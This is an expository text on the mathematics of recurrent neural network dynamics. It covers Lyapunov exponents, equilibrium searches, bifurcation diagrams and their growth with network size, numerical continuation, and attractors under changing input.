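The dimension of a chaotic network's attractor measures how much of the state space it takes up. It can be calculated from the network's N Lyapunov exponents, which are the average rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink along a trajectory. The sum of the largest k exponents is the growth rate of a small k-dimensional volume, and the attractor dimension is the value of k at which this sum falls to zero, interpolating between whole numbers. For exponents of 0.3, 0 and −0.9, a small area grows at a rate of 0.3 and a small three-dimensional volume shrinks at a rate of 0.6. The sum falls to zero a third of the way from two to three dimensions, so the attractor dimension is about 2.33.

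Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, computed all the Lyapunov exponents for the standard random model. They tracked a set of small disturbances to a trajectory and regularly reset them to be at right angles so that the fastest-growing one did not swamp the rest. When they plotted the ordered exponents against rank divided by N, large networks of different sizes gave the same curve, so the attractor dimension grows in proportion to N. As the coupling strength increases, the dimension rises to a peak of less than 10% of N.

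In this result, more than nine tenths of the possible directions drop out even though the connections have no structure, but a tenth of 1,000 neurons is still 100 dimensions. Yang and colleagues found that an even smaller fraction of dimensions remained in their model, below 4%. They still warned against calling the dynamics low-dimensional for practical purposes, because the number of dimensions keeps growing with the network.

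The attractor dimension differs from the dimension neuroscientists usually report, which comes from principal component analysis and measures how many straight directions the activity spreads across. A cycle that bends through twenty directions has an attractor dimension of 1, but principal component analysis could give a dimension of up to 20. Engelken and colleagues showed that the principal-component dimension also depends on whether one analyses the neurons' inputs or outputs.

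Methods that estimate attractor dimension from samples of activity need exponentially more data as the dimension grows. The Lyapunov method avoids this because it uses the network's equations, which are always available for an artificial network. But it still takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues computed full sets of Lyapunov exponents only for networks of 500 neurons, and just the largest tenth for networks of 2,000.

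A theoretical formula for the whole set of exponents took much longer. Sompolinsky and colleagues, who introduced the random model in 1988, named it as an open problem. David Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, solved it for the limit of very large networks, and the solution agrees closely with simulations of 4,096 neurons. Clark had assumed that the problem was analytically intractable, but GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, produced a first derivation in 100 minutes of independent work. He then simplified the derivation with help from GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An expert's belief that a calculation is intractable is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. Still, the theory describes what almost all very large random networks have in common, not the phase portrait of any one of them.

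### Why a search cannot show that its list is complete

Simulating a network forward in time finds attractors but almost never saddles. To find saddles as well, researchers use root-finding. They choose a starting state and adjust it step by step until the network's rate of change reaches zero. They repeat this from many starting states and merge the duplicates.

Each equilibrium the search finds is easy to check, but the search can miss others. An equilibrium's catchment, the set of starting states from which the search reaches it, can be tiny.

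Yang and colleagues ran one of the most thorough searches of this kind, using between one and ten million starting states for each network, but it was feasible only up to 200 neurons. They kept adding starting states until they had found each known equilibrium 30 times on average. At that point, the search would almost certainly have found an equilibrium with an average catchment. It would find one with a catchment a hundredth of that size only 0.3 times on average, and so miss it about three times in four. This rule is reasonable for their purpose, estimating how the number of equilibria grows with N, but it cannot guarantee that the list for any one network is complete.

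Their neurons have an activation function made of two straight pieces, which does allow an exact check of each candidate. Every equilibrium corresponds to a pattern of active and silent neurons, and solving a set of linear equations shows whether a given pattern has an equilibrium. Checking every pattern would prove the list complete, but 200 neurons have about 10⁶⁰ patterns. Exact searches are practical for some piecewise-linear networks with simpler connections. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) compared such a search with an approximate one on a network with 17 equilibria. Given the same number of matrix inversions, the approximate search generally missed some of the equilibria.

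Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, proposed a more systematic method than searching from scattered starting points. The method uses all the states in which the network's velocity points along a chosen direction, forwards or backwards. These states normally form a curve that includes every equilibrium, because the velocity there is zero, so one can find equilibria by following the curve. With one neuron, the curve is the whole state space, so following it finds every equilibrium. With more neurons, the curve may have several separate pieces, and following one does not reveal whether others exist.

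For CTRNNs, the Poincaré-Hopf theorem from topology gives a partial check on whether a search has found every equilibrium. The flow always points inwards at the edges of the range of possible outputs, so if no equilibrium has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, equilibria with an even number of unstable directions outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. A single bistable neuron, for example, has two stable equilibria and one unstable one. A list that breaks this rule is incomplete, but a list that obeys it may be incomplete too, because a saddle-node bifurcation creates one equilibrium of each kind, and missing both leaves the difference unchanged.

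Most researchers who use root-finding want only the equilibria near the states that a network visits. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) drew its starting states from the trained network's own activity. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used only six starting states for each rhythm: the rhythm's average state and five slightly disturbed copies of it. This is a sensible way to explain observed behaviour, but a poor way to show that a robot's controller has no dangerous attractor that an unusual disturbance could trigger. Root-finding also looks only for equilibria, so even a perfect search would miss cycles and chaotic attractors.

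### Neurons that are stuck

Many neurons in a CTRNN may not count as full dimensions, although each has so far. For example, if a neuron has a self-weight of 6 and its input from the rest of the network can only range from −2 to 3, its long-run state can vary only when its bias is between −6.415 and −0.585. Below that range, its net input never reaches −3.415, so it always ends up off. Above that range, its net input never falls below −2.585, so it always ends up on. Beer and Daniels call a neuron active if its long-run state can vary, and the effective dimension is the number of active neurons. A stuck neuron's output still moves a little, so removing it is an approximation, but a good one when the neuron is well into the flat part of its activation curve.

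The savings can be large. If nine of fourteen unconnected neurons are stuck, the number of equilibria falls from 4,782,969 to 3⁵ = 243.

Beer and Daniels examined how often neurons get stuck when a network's parameters are random. They drew biases, connection weights and self-weights uniformly from −10 to 10. As networks grow, the probability that every neuron is active dips at first and then rises towards 1, while the probability of any fixed, nonzero number of stuck neurons falls to 0. The effective dimension of large random networks of this kind is therefore almost always the full state dimension.

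Each new neuron adds a connection, which widens the range of input the others might receive. Once most neurons are active, each addition moves both edges of the average active range outwards by 2.5. The biases still lie between −10 and 10, so hardly any soon fall outside the active range.

The parameter ranges determine how soon this happens. If the biases can range from −20 to 20, the dip is much deeper, the recovery is slower, and two-dimensional dynamics are more common in four-neuron networks than in two-neuron ones. Halving the range of connection weights has a similar effect. Halving the range of biases or doubling the range of connection weights makes full activity take over sooner.

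The person who sets up an evolutionary search chooses these ranges, so the result need not hold for evolved controllers. The result also assumes that every neuron connects to every other. If each neuron received input from only five others, its input range would stop growing, and some share of the neurons could stay stuck however large the network became. The effective dimension would still grow with N, but more slowly. Beer and Daniels suggested studying different architectures as a next step. Evolved networks are also not random samples, and selection could favour parameters that keep neurons active or ones that leave them stuck.

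A neuron is active in this sense if its parameters do not fix its long-run state, but it may still sit near one extreme most of the time. In the evolved walking circuits that Beer, Chiel and Gallagher analysed, only some neurons switch at any one moment, so the number of dimensions to analyse at that moment can be smaller than the effective dimension.

Beer and Daniels replaced the 250 million four-dimensional integrals with (N − M + 1)(N − M + 2) one-dimensional ones, where N is the number of neurons and M is the number that are active. If all the neurons are stuck, that means 30 integrals for four neurons and 240 for fourteen. Their method treats a neuron's self-weight separately from the weights it receives from other neurons. Only the sum of those other weights matters, and the sum of uniformly distributed random numbers has a known distribution, so a single integral over the sum replaces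 a separate integral over each weight. They also stored intermediate results for reuse.

The calculation is simpler still for one particular network. The analyst adds up each neuron's negative incoming weights and, separately, its positive ones to get the range of its possible input, then compares that range with its bias to see whether the neuron is stuck. A stuck neuron supplies a nearly constant input to the others, which narrows their ranges, so the analyst repeats the check until nothing changes. This takes at most N rounds of simple arithmetic and is practical for thousands of neurons. The analyst then has to work out the joint phase portrait of only the remaining neurons.

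## How the bifurcation diagram outgrows the network

A bifurcation diagram shows where in parameter space the phase portrait changes qualitatively, and parameter space gains dimensions faster than state space as neurons are added. A fully connected CTRNN with N neurons has N² + 2N parameters, which is 8 for two neurons and 224 for fourteen. A single neuron has three, and its diagram fits on a page only because it can leave out the time constant.

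### Codimension

The codimension of a bifurcation is the smallest number of parameters that must be tuned together to reach it. This equals the number of independent conditions the bifurcation imposes, beyond the requirement that the network be at an equilibrium. For the single neuron, a saddle-node bifurcation has one such condition, a zero eigenvalue, so it has codimension 1 and occurs along curves on the chart. The cusp adds a second condition, so it has codimension 2 and occurs at a point.

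In a space of d parameters, a bifurcation of codimension k generally fills a set of dimension d − k. Gross (2021), in *Not One, but Many Critical States*, uses this count to correct the common picture of bifurcations as isolated points, which is how they look only when one parameter varies. For a fourteen-neuron CTRNN, the parameter settings that put an equilibrium at a saddle-node bifurcation form a 223-dimensional set.

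Codimension is therefore distinct from both the state dimension (14 here) and the number of parameters (224). A Hopf bifurcation has codimension 1 whether the network has two neurons or two hundred. Varying a single parameter will often reveal codimension-1 bifurcations but will almost always miss those of codimension 2, just as a walker crossing a field will cross a footpath but is unlikely to step on a particular coin.

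### The local bifurcations

A bifurcation is local if it can be detected from the flow near one equilibrium. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Beer, 2021) gives the conditions for every generic local bifurcation of codimension 1 or 2 in a CTRNN. "Generic" excludes bifurcations that need a special symmetry.

| Bifurcation | Codimension | Condition at the equilibrium | Fewest neurons |
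|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node | 1 | One eigenvalue is zero | 1 |
| Hopf | 1 | A complex pair of eigenvalues has zero real part | 2 |
| Cusp | 2 | One eigenvalue is zero, and so is the quadratic term of the flow in its direction | 1 |
| Bogdanov-Takens | 2 | Two eigenvalues are zero | 2 |
| Generalized Hopf | 2 | A complex pair has zero real part, and the term that decides whether the new cycle is stable is also zero | 2 |
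| Zero-Hopf | 2 | One eigenvalue is zero and a complex pair has zero real part | 3 |
| Hopf-Hopf | 2 | Two complex pairs have zero real part | 4 |

The last column follows from an N-neuron network having N eigenvalues. A Hopf-Hopf bifurcation needs four eigenvalues, so it cannot occur in a three-neuron network.

Each codimension-2 bifurcation is a point where codimension-1 bifurcations meet or change character. Two saddle-node curves meet at a cusp. A Hopf curve ends on a saddle-node curve at a Bogdanov-Takens point. A generalized Hopf point divides a Hopf curve into two parts. On one part, a small stable cycle appears when the equilibrium loses stability, then grows gradually. On the other, an unstable cycle shrinks onto the equilibrium, and the state then jumps to a distant attractor. Near zero-Hopf and Hopf-Hopf points, the network can combine two rhythms with unrelated periods or become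 chaotic.

Networks with more than four neurons add bifurcations of higher codimension, but no new entries to this table. Three complex pairs of eigenvalues can reach zero real part together in a six-neuron network, which is a codimension-3 bifurcation, and seven pairs can do so in a fourteen-neuron network, which is codimension 7. The list of possible bifurcations therefore gets longer as the network grows.

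### A two-neuron diagram

Beer worked through a two-neuron network in which neuron 1 excites both itself and neuron 2 with a weight of 10, while neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1 with a weight of −10 and excites itself with a weight of 2. Beer set every time constant to 1, which leaves six parameters for two neurons, 12 for three and 20 for four. Fixing the four weights as well leaves only the two net inputs, so the diagram fits on a plane.

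The trick is to start with the slopes of the neurons' activation functions. At an equilibrium with outputs x₁ and x₂, the slopes are ψ₁ = x₁(1 − x₁) and ψ₂ = x₂(1 − x₂), and both lie between 0 and 1/4. The Jacobian depends on the state only through these slopes. Its trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, and its determinant, which is their product, are

trace = 10ψ₁ + 2ψ₂ − 2

determinant = 120ψ₁ψ₂ − 10ψ₁ − 2ψ₂ + 1

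A saddle-node bifurcation needs a zero determinant, which gives ψ₂ = (10ψ₁ − 1)/(120ψ₁ − 2). A Hopf bifurcation needs a zero trace, which gives the line ψ₁ = (1 − ψ₂)/5, and a positive determinant, which restricts it to part of that line. The trace and determinant are both zero at ψ₁ ≈ 0.191 and ψ₂ ≈ 0.044, the only Bogdanov-Takens point in the space of slopes.

Converting slopes back to net inputs takes two steps. Each slope comes from two possible outputs, x = (1 ± √(1 − 4ψ))/2, one above 0.5 and one below. The equilibrium equations then give the net inputs directly:

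u₁ = ln(x₁/(1 − x₁)) − 10x₁ + 10x₂

u₂ = ln(x₂/(1 − x₂)) − 10x₁ − 2x₂

With two choices for each neuron, the single Bogdanov-Takens point becomes four. The whole diagram has eight codimension-2 points:

| Bifurcation | Net inputs (u₁, u₂) |
|---|---|
| Bogdanov-Takens | (−5.91, −10.55), (−3.18, −5.71), (3.18, −6.29), (5.91, −1.45) |
| Generalized Hopf | (−4.93, −9.75), (4.93, −2.25) |
| Cusp | (−3.00, −5.29), (3.00, −6.71) |

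The bifurcation diagram has two saddle-node curves, each with one cusp and two Bogdanov-Takens points. Two Hopf curves connect them. Each runs from a Bogdanov-Takens point on one saddle-node curve to one on the other and passes through a generalized Hopf point. Midway between the Hopf curves, at net inputs of 0 and −6, the only equilibrium has both outputs at 0.5. It is unstable, so by the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem the network must cycle.

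This explains a two-neuron network well, but the explanation holds only for these four weights and also depends on the time constants. Making the time constants unequal would move the Hopf curves but leave the saddle-node curves in place.

### Where the formulas run out

Even in this example, the cusp condition leads to a sixth-degree polynomial in ψ₁, which is easiest to solve numerically. Beer also had to solve some of the conditions for three- and four-neuron circuits numerically.

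The Hopf condition, which requires two eigenvalues to add up to zero, becomes harder to solve as the network grows. If all the slopes but one are known, the condition is a polynomial equation of degree N − 1 in the remaining slope. The equation is linear for two neurons, quadratic for three and cubic for four. There is no general formula for the roots of polynomials above degree four, so there is none for the remaining slope in networks of six or more neurons.

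Beer and Daniels mention exact expressions for the saddle-node and Hopf conditions that hold for any number of neurons. These expressions are equations that the parameters must satisfy, in which a determinant equals zero. For a hundred neurons, finding all the parameter settings that make the determinant zero is much harder than writing it down.

### Why the diagram grows so fast

The doubling that turned one Bogdanov-Takens point into four happens once for each neuron. In a network of N neurons, a piece of a bifurcation surface in the space of slopes can therefore become up to 2ᴺ pieces in the space of net inputs, which is 16,384 for fourteen neurons and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Some pieces join up, as in the two-neuron example, where the saddle-node curve became four arcs that joined in pairs at x₁ = 0.5. The pieces also come in mirror images, because replacing every output x with 1 −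 x preserves the slopes, but this symmetry only halves the work.

The usual test for a Hopf bifurcation grows more slowly. It uses a matrix whose eigenvalues are the sums of all pairs of the Jacobian's eigenvalues, so its determinant is zero when a pair adds up to zero. A further check is needed because two real eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign also add up to zero. The matrix has N(N − 1)/2 rows, which is 91 for fourteen neurons and 4,950 for a hundred. A determinant that large is impractical to write out as a formula, but this matters much less when testing one equilibrium numerically, since a computer can find the hundred eigenvalues of the original Jacobian in milliseconds.

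The bifurcations of codimension 2 also move when a third parameter changes, and they can collide, appear or vanish at bifurcations of codimension 3. *The Complexity of Dynamics in Small Neural Circuits* (Fasoli, Cattani and Panzeri, 2016) gives an example from a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Strengthening the connections among the excitatory neurons made the two saddle-node curves in the diagram meet and split again, and the number of cusps rose from two to four. Strengthening these connections further removed the Hopf curves and the Bogdanov-Takens points.

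A two-parameter diagram is therefore only a slice through the full parameter space. A fourteen-neuron network has 24,976 pairs of parameters, and the diagram for each pair also depends on the other 222 parameters. *Metabifurcation analysis of a mean field model of the cortex* (2010) deals with this by sorting two-parameter diagrams from many parameter sets into families according to how their saddle-node curves divide the plane. It found two main families and showed that changing a third parameter can turn one into the other. This overview is useful, but it depends on the diagrams falling into a few families, and those of a large evolved network may not.

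Global bifurcations are harder still, because no test at a single equilibrium detects them. In a homoclinic bifurcation, for example, a cycle grows until it touches a saddle. As the cycle gets closer to the saddle, the state spends longer near it on each lap, and at the bifurcation the period becomes infinite. To find the bifurcation, an analyst has to follow the trajectory that leaves the saddle and check whether it returns there, which depends on the flow along the whole route.

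The growth remains exponential even when the neurons are simpler. *Optimized brute-force algorithms for the bifurcation analysis of a spin-glass-like neural network* (Fasoli and Panzeri, 2017) studies networks whose neurons are either on or off and update in discrete steps. For each pattern of on and off neurons, a simple formula gives the exact range of inputs over which the pattern is stationary, but a network of N neurons has 2ᴺ patterns to check. The number of possible oscillations grows much faster, because any sequence of distinct patterns might be one. Two neurons allow 20 possible oscillations, three allow 16,064, and four allow more than a trillion.

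Fasoli and Panzeri avoided that list by simulating the network from every pattern at each point on a grid of inputs, which brings the computation back down to 2ᴺ simulations per grid point. However, this search can miss an oscillation that exists only between grid points. They also wrote a faster algorithm for sparsely connected networks.

### Haschke and Steil's limit of three neurons

In *Input Space Bifurcation Manifolds of RNNs*, Haschke and Steil (2004) kept the weights of a recurrent network fixed and treated the external inputs, one per neuron, as parameters. Their networks update in discrete steps, so local bifurcations occur when an eigenvalue reaches an absolute value of 1. They used the slopes of the activation functions to derive formulas for the bifurcation surfaces, and drew the surfaces for three neurons. The surfaces let them choose inputs that give a small oscillating circuit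 a desired frequency and amplitude. They note that nobody could have found such surfaces in reasonable time by simulating the network and inspecting its output.

They concluded that computing and drawing the diagram is no longer feasible beyond three neurons, because of the 2ᴺ branches. Haschke's thesis, *Bifurcations in discrete-time neural networks*, therefore examines only selected slices of parameter space and specially structured networks. These diagrams cover only codimension-1 bifurcations of equilibria, not bifurcations of higher codimension, bifurcations of cycles or global bifurcations.

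With four inputs, the bifurcation set can't be drawn directly because it is a three-dimensional object in a four-dimensional space. Faster hardware hasn't changed that, but since 2004 it has added two or three neurons to the size of network for which the set can be computed. Suppose an analyst samples a surface at 100 values of each slope except one, solves for the remaining slope, and converts the result to every branch. That makes 80,000 points for three neurons and 16 million for four, which is now a small job. Six neurons need about 640 billion points, which is a very large job, and fourteen need about 10³⁰.

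Fasoli, Cattani and Panzeri drew detailed diagrams for a network of eight excitatory and two inhibitory neurons. This was possible because the neurons within each group were identical and received the same input. While inhibition is weak, the equilibria then depend on two unknowns instead of ten, and the diagram has two axes. Strong inhibition makes the two inhibitory neurons settle at different levels, which creates new branches with their own bifurcations. Even with this symmetry, Fasoli and colleagues could find no formula for the cusps or generalized Hopf points, and they kept to two inhibitory neurons partly because a thorough study with more would have been too hard to follow. An evolved network's weights usually all differ, so it can't be simplified this way.

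### Does it matter if most of these bifurcations are rare?

Saddle-node bifurcations matter because they separate regions of parameter space in which the network behaves differently, even though randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of landing exactly on one. Bifurcations of high codimension therefore can't be ignored just because they too occupy a vanishing share of parameter space.

Codimension-2 bifurcations determine the layout of those boundaries. Someone who knows the eight codimension-2 points in the two-neuron example, and which curves pass through each, can sketch most of the diagram without computing anything else. These points are also the best places to start looking for global bifurcations, because a curve of homoclinic bifurcations begins at each Bogdanov-Takens point, and a curve along which two cycles merge and vanish begins at each generalized Hopf point. Beer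 used codimension-2 points to find and trace several global bifurcations that no local condition would have revealed.

Gross also argues that real systems may sit at such points. He estimates that the brain has between tens and billions of effective parameters, and its connections keep changing. If some process holds the brain at the edge of one bifurcation, it can drift along that bifurcation's huge surface until it meets others, and may end up where many of them coincide. This argument about brains is speculative and relies on a process that keeps adjusting the parameters. A typical evolved CTRNN has fixed weights during its life, so the argument would apply to it only if selection favoured networks at such points.

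An analyst may not need bifurcations of every codimension. There is good reason to study codimension-2 points, because they organize two-parameter diagrams, which people can read. That reason doesn't apply to a codimension-7 point, which organizes a seven-parameter diagram that nobody can read.

### Looking only at the slice an agent visits

A more promising approach is to ignore most of parameter space. A finished robot controller has fixed weights, biases and time constants, and only its sensor readings change. *Neurodynamics in the Sensorimotor Loop* treats those readings as parameters of the network, assuming they change slowly enough for the network to settle onto an attractor at each value. The robot then moves through a family of phase portraits with only one parameter per sensor, or two in the case of the obstacle-avoiding robot of Pasemann, Hülse and Zahedi.

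Haschke and Steil argued that a low-dimensional slice keeps the complicated structure, because the bifurcation condition still involves the states of all the neurons. A simple network shows that they are right. Suppose thirteen copies of the switch, each with self-weight 6 and net input −3, send weak connections of different strengths to a fourteenth neuron, also with self-weight 6. The thirteen receive nothing in return, so together they have 3¹³ equilibria. Each equilibrium gives the fourteenth neuron a slightly different total input, which shifts the two edges of its bistable range. If only the fourteenth neuron's external input varies, the diagram has 3,188,646 saddle-node bifurcations along its single axis. A stable equilibrium appears or disappears at 16,384 of them.

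But a robot with this controller would encounter almost none of them. At any moment, its thirteen switches are in one pattern, and for that pattern the fourteenth neuron jumps on at one input value and off at another. An analyst needs only the pattern and those two values to explain what the robot does. So Haschke and Steil's reply matters mainly to someone who must rule out every unwanted attractor.

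Other robots may encounter many more bifurcations. If the thirteen switches also responded to the input, each jump could change the pattern and move the other edges. The analyst would have to follow the jumps in order, much as Beer, Chiel and Gallagher followed the chain of switches in their walking circuits.

### Following one branch numerically

Numerical continuation follows a branch of equilibria as a parameter changes. It starts from one known equilibrium, which a simulation can supply. The program extends the branch in a straight line to estimate the equilibrium after a small parameter change, then corrects the estimate with a root-finding method, usually Newton's. It repeats these steps along the branch and checks the eigenvalues as it goes. When the real part of an eigenvalue or a complex pair changes sign, the program has passed a bifurcation and can then locate it more precisely.

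The method needs a refinement to get past a saddle-node bifurcation. On the lower branch of the single switch with self-weight 6, increasing the net input works until the bifurcation at −2.585. Just beyond that value, Newton's method has no nearby equilibrium to find. Pseudo-arclength continuation avoids the problem by stepping along the curve instead of along the parameter axis. The net input can then decrease again while the output keeps rising, so the program rounds the bend, follows the unstable branch to the second bend at −3.415, and continues up the upper branch.

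To make a two-parameter diagram, the program adds the bifurcation condition to the equations and lets a second parameter vary. It then traces the curve of bifurcations and can detect cusps and Bogdanov-Takens points along it. Similar methods follow cycles by solving for a starting state and a period after which the trajectory returns to that state.

None of these steps requires a list of 2ᴺ branches. The largest computation is solving N linear equations at each correction, which takes well under a second for a thousand neurons. For larger systems, *BifurcationKit.jl*, a current software package, uses iterative solvers and eigenvalue methods that don't need to store the full Jacobian. According to SciML's documentation for the package, researchers have used it on graphics processors for problems with millions of unknowns. Those problems usually come from physics, where each unknown interacts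 with only a few neighbours, so a densely connected network of that size would require much more computation.

*The Complexity of Dynamics in Small Neural Circuits* warns that standard continuation programs can miss bifurcations in highly symmetric networks, where several eigenvalues reach zero at once. *The role of node dynamics in shaping emergent functional connectivity patterns* (2019) examined a model of 78 brain regions with six equations each. It describes full numerical analysis of the 468 equations as computationally demanding and instead linearizes them around an equilibrium, which was enough to locate the whole network's saddle-node and Hopf bifurcations in a two-parameter plane.

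Continuation can miss separate branches, as can the curve-following method of Katz and Reggia, so it cannot show that the diagram is complete. It also does not determine where the state will go after a branch ends at a saddle-node bifurcation, so the analyst has to run a simulation from there.

The results can also be hard to interpret. *Mathematical studies of the dynamics of finite-size binary neural networks* (2019) argues that continuation gives no analytical intuition about the mechanisms behind a change in dynamics. For example, a plot can show that a network starts to oscillate when a sensor reading passes 0.4, but not which connections are responsible. This is partly due to how people use the method, since an analyst can check which neurons take part in the unstable direction at the bifurcation, or repeat the continuation after weakening a connection. For networks of hundreds of neurons,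 there is little alternative to numerical methods like continuation. *An Investigation of the Dynamical Transitions in Harmonically Driven Random Networks* notes that analytical studies of bifurcations have covered networks of fewer than ten neurons, and that numerical methods are the main tool for anything larger.

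## Changing input and the missing phase portrait

A phase portrait gives each state one direction of motion. When a network's input changes, the network can move in different directions from the same state at different times, so no single portrait describes it. The lecture notes *Nonautonomous systems* show this with dx/dt = sin t, an equation far simpler than a neuron's. At any value, x rises at some times and falls at others, so x alone does not determine what happens next. The equation also has no equilibrium, because x stops only for an instant before it reverses.

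A system is autonomous if its rule of motion stays the same over time, and non-autonomous otherwise. Phase portraits, counts of equilibria and bifurcation diagrams all assume an autonomous network, whose net inputs stay constant, but a working robot's sensor readings rarely stay constant. Two neurons with constant input can never be chaotic, but this guarantee no longer holds once the input varies. Under a rhythmic input, the trajectory can return to an earlier state at a different point in the rhythm and take a different path from there.

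### Freezing the input

Beer proposed a way of handling this in his 1995 study of small CTRNNs. The analyst draws a phase portrait for each value the input takes, holding the input constant at that value. At each moment the state follows the flow in the portrait for the current input. When the input changes, the state continues from where it is but follows the flow in the new portrait.

Studies that treat a robot's sensor readings as parameters assume that this input changes slowly. If it changes slowly enough, the analyst only has to follow one attractor until it disappears at a bifurcation, then find where the state goes next. The University of Exeter's *Tipping points and non-autonomous systems?* (2024) describes this slow case, in which the number of stable states can change suddenly, and notes that faster forcing adds "rate dependent" effects.

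"Slowly" here means slowly compared with the time the network takes to recover from a small disturbance. For the single neuron with self-weight 6, resting in its low state, recovery takes about 1.7 time constants at a net input of −3 and about 7.6 at −2.6, and the recovery time becomes infinite at the bifurcation at −2.585. The condition therefore always fails near a saddle-node bifurcation, however slowly the input changes. For example, when the net input rises by only 0.01 per time constant, a numerical solution shows that the output does not pass 0.50 until about 14 time constants after the low state has vanished, when the net input has reached about −2.44. The frozen portraits correctly predict that the output will jump, but they put the jump too early.

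Fast changes in input don't reduce the number of stable responses if the changes are small enough. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) proved this in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* for networks that update in discrete steps. If such a network has several stable equilibria at some constant input, and nearby states approach each of them at every step, then it has at least as many stable responses to any input that stays close enough to that value, no matter how quickly the input varies. The single neuron likewise cannot switch between its two stable states while its net input stays within the range that allows both.

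### A pulse that is too short

The frozen portraits fail when the input changes quickly and by a lot. In the earlier example, a neuron is resting in its low state when a pulse raises its net input from −3 to −2. The frozen portrait at −2 has only the high attractor, but the neuron stays on after the pulse only if its output has passed 0.50 by the time the pulse ends.

The time needed to reach 0.50 comes from the neuron's own equation. During the pulse, τ dx/dt = S(6x − 2) − x. Dividing through gives the time the output spends on each small step dx, and adding up the steps gives

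T = τ ∫ dx / (S(6x − 2) − x), from x = 0.07 to x = 0.50

The denominator is about 0.10 for outputs up to 0.15 and rises to 0.23 at 0.50, so the output climbs slowly at first. Evaluating the integral numerically gives T ≈ 3.1τ. A pulse of 3.0τ leaves the neuron off, and a pulse of 3.2τ switches it on permanently.

The same integral gives the shortest effective pulse at other heights:

| Net input during the pulse | Attractors in the frozen portrait | Shortest pulse that switches the neuron on, in time constants |
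|---|---|---|
| −2.6 | 2 | None is long enough |
| −2.5 | 1 | 14.6 |
| −2 | 1 | 3.1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Even a very strong pulse must last at least 0.62 time constants, because the output can rise no faster than it would if S were 1 throughout. The frozen portraits in the last four rows have the same structure, but the required pulse durations differ by a factor of 18.

The frozen portraits are still useful. The boundary at 0.50 comes from the portrait at −3, and the integral uses the speed of the flow at −2, which a full portrait includes but a list of attractors does not. For a single neuron, the two portraits and the duration of the pulse are enough to predict the outcome. With fourteen neurons, the analyst has to know which side of a 13-dimensional boundary the state is on when the pulse ends. One simulation can determine this, but only for one pulse and one starting state.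 A phase portrait is valuable because it covers every starting state at once, and no drawing does the same for every possible history of the input.

### Attractors that move

In the theory of non-autonomous systems, the attractor changes over time instead of staying fixed. Manjunath, Tiňo and Jaeger give a simple example in *Theory of Input Driven Dynamical Systems*. The state x is a number between 0 and 1, which the system replaces with 1 − x² on even-numbered steps and with x² on odd-numbered steps. From almost every starting state, the system approaches one of two repeating sequences: 0, 1, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 0, 1.

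The two responses have opposite values at every step, but both visit only the numbers 0 and 1, so calling the set {0, 1} the attractor would hide that there are two different responses. An attractor under changing input therefore has to be a sequence of states, or of sets of states, with one entry for each moment.

Each of the two sequences is an entire solution, meaning a trajectory that obeys the changing rule at every moment from the infinite past to the infinite future. An ordinary simulation is not an entire solution, because it starts at an arbitrary time from a state the analyst chose.

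The pullback attractor consists of all the entire solutions. To find its entry for noon, we can imagine starting the network from every possible state at eleven o'clock and recording all the states it could be in at noon, then repeating this with a start at ten o'clock, at nine, and so on. The set of possible states at noon shrinks as the start moves back, and the entry for noon is the set that remains in the limit.

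The states that remain can include many more than the stable responses. For the neuron with self-weight 6 at a constant net input of −3, the whole interval from 0.07 to 0.93 remains, including both stable states, the unstable one and every state in between.

A network has the echo state property for a given input if it has exactly one entire solution. Intuitively, the network's starting state eventually stops affecting its activity, which becomes an "echo" of the input alone. The concept comes from reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a network's random internal connections fixed and train only its output connections. Researchers in that field have usually treated the loss of the property as a sign that the network is unreliable.

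Ceni and colleagues borrowed an example to show that the echo state property can mislead. A one-variable system has an input of 2/3 until time zero and 1.5 afterwards. Its only entire solution is to remain at zero, so it has the echo state property. After time zero, however, zero repels every nearby state, and every trajectory that starts away from zero settles near 0.41 or −0.41. The pullback attractor depends on which states the past input attracted, so it may give no indication of where the state will go once the input has changed.

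### Counting stable responses

Ceni and colleagues therefore count only the entire solutions that attract every state in some neighbourhood, and attract them equally well no matter when the network starts. The echo index is the number of these solutions, provided that together they attract almost every starting state and never come arbitrarily close to one another. A chaotic network, for example, has no echo index.

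Some tasks require an echo index above 1. Suppose a network has to keep a running total of the numbers it receives, starting again from 0 whenever the total reaches 3. The same inputs must lead to three different sequences of totals, depending on the starting total, so the network needs three stable responses.

The self-weight-6 neuron shows how the echo index can depend on how long input pulses last. In this example, the net input alternates between −3 and pulses of −2, with gaps long enough for the output to recover. If the pulses last less than about 3.1 time constants, a neuron that starts low keeps returning to its low state and one that starts high stays high, so the index is 2. If they last longer, the first pulse switches a low neuron to its high state permanently, so the index is 1, even though the frozen portraits are the same in both cases.

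Ceni and colleagues' own example is a single neuron that updates in discrete steps according to

x[k+1] = tanh(1.01x[k] + w u[k+1])

The input u is a random number between −1 and 1, redrawn at each step, and w sets its strength. Without input, the neuron has two stable states, near 0.17 and −0.17. Ceni and colleagues kept the self-weight at 1.01 and ran the neuron from ten starting states with the same random sequence at three input strengths. At w = 0.0006, the trajectories settled into two groups, giving an echo index of 2. At w = 0.01, they all merged into one response, which switched irregularly between the neighbourhoods of the two former states. At w = 0.05, they merged into one response that wandered around zero.

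The first result follows from the frozen portraits, because each keeps both stable states as long as the input term stays below about 0.0007. The portraits are much less helpful at w = 0.01, where about 93% of the inputs leave only one stable state, sometimes the upper and sometimes the lower, so the surviving attractor can change from one step to the next. The neuron needs about 50 steps to recover from a disturbance near either of its undisturbed stable states, and it responds to the accumulated effect of many inputs.

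Basin boundaries move too. In a two-neuron example whose input switched at random between two values, Ceni and colleagues proved that every possible sequence of the two values has two stable responses. The line between the two basins shifts at every step. They started two simulations 10⁻¹¹ apart, on opposite sides of this line. The trajectories were practically indistinguishable for about 230 steps, then separated towards different responses.

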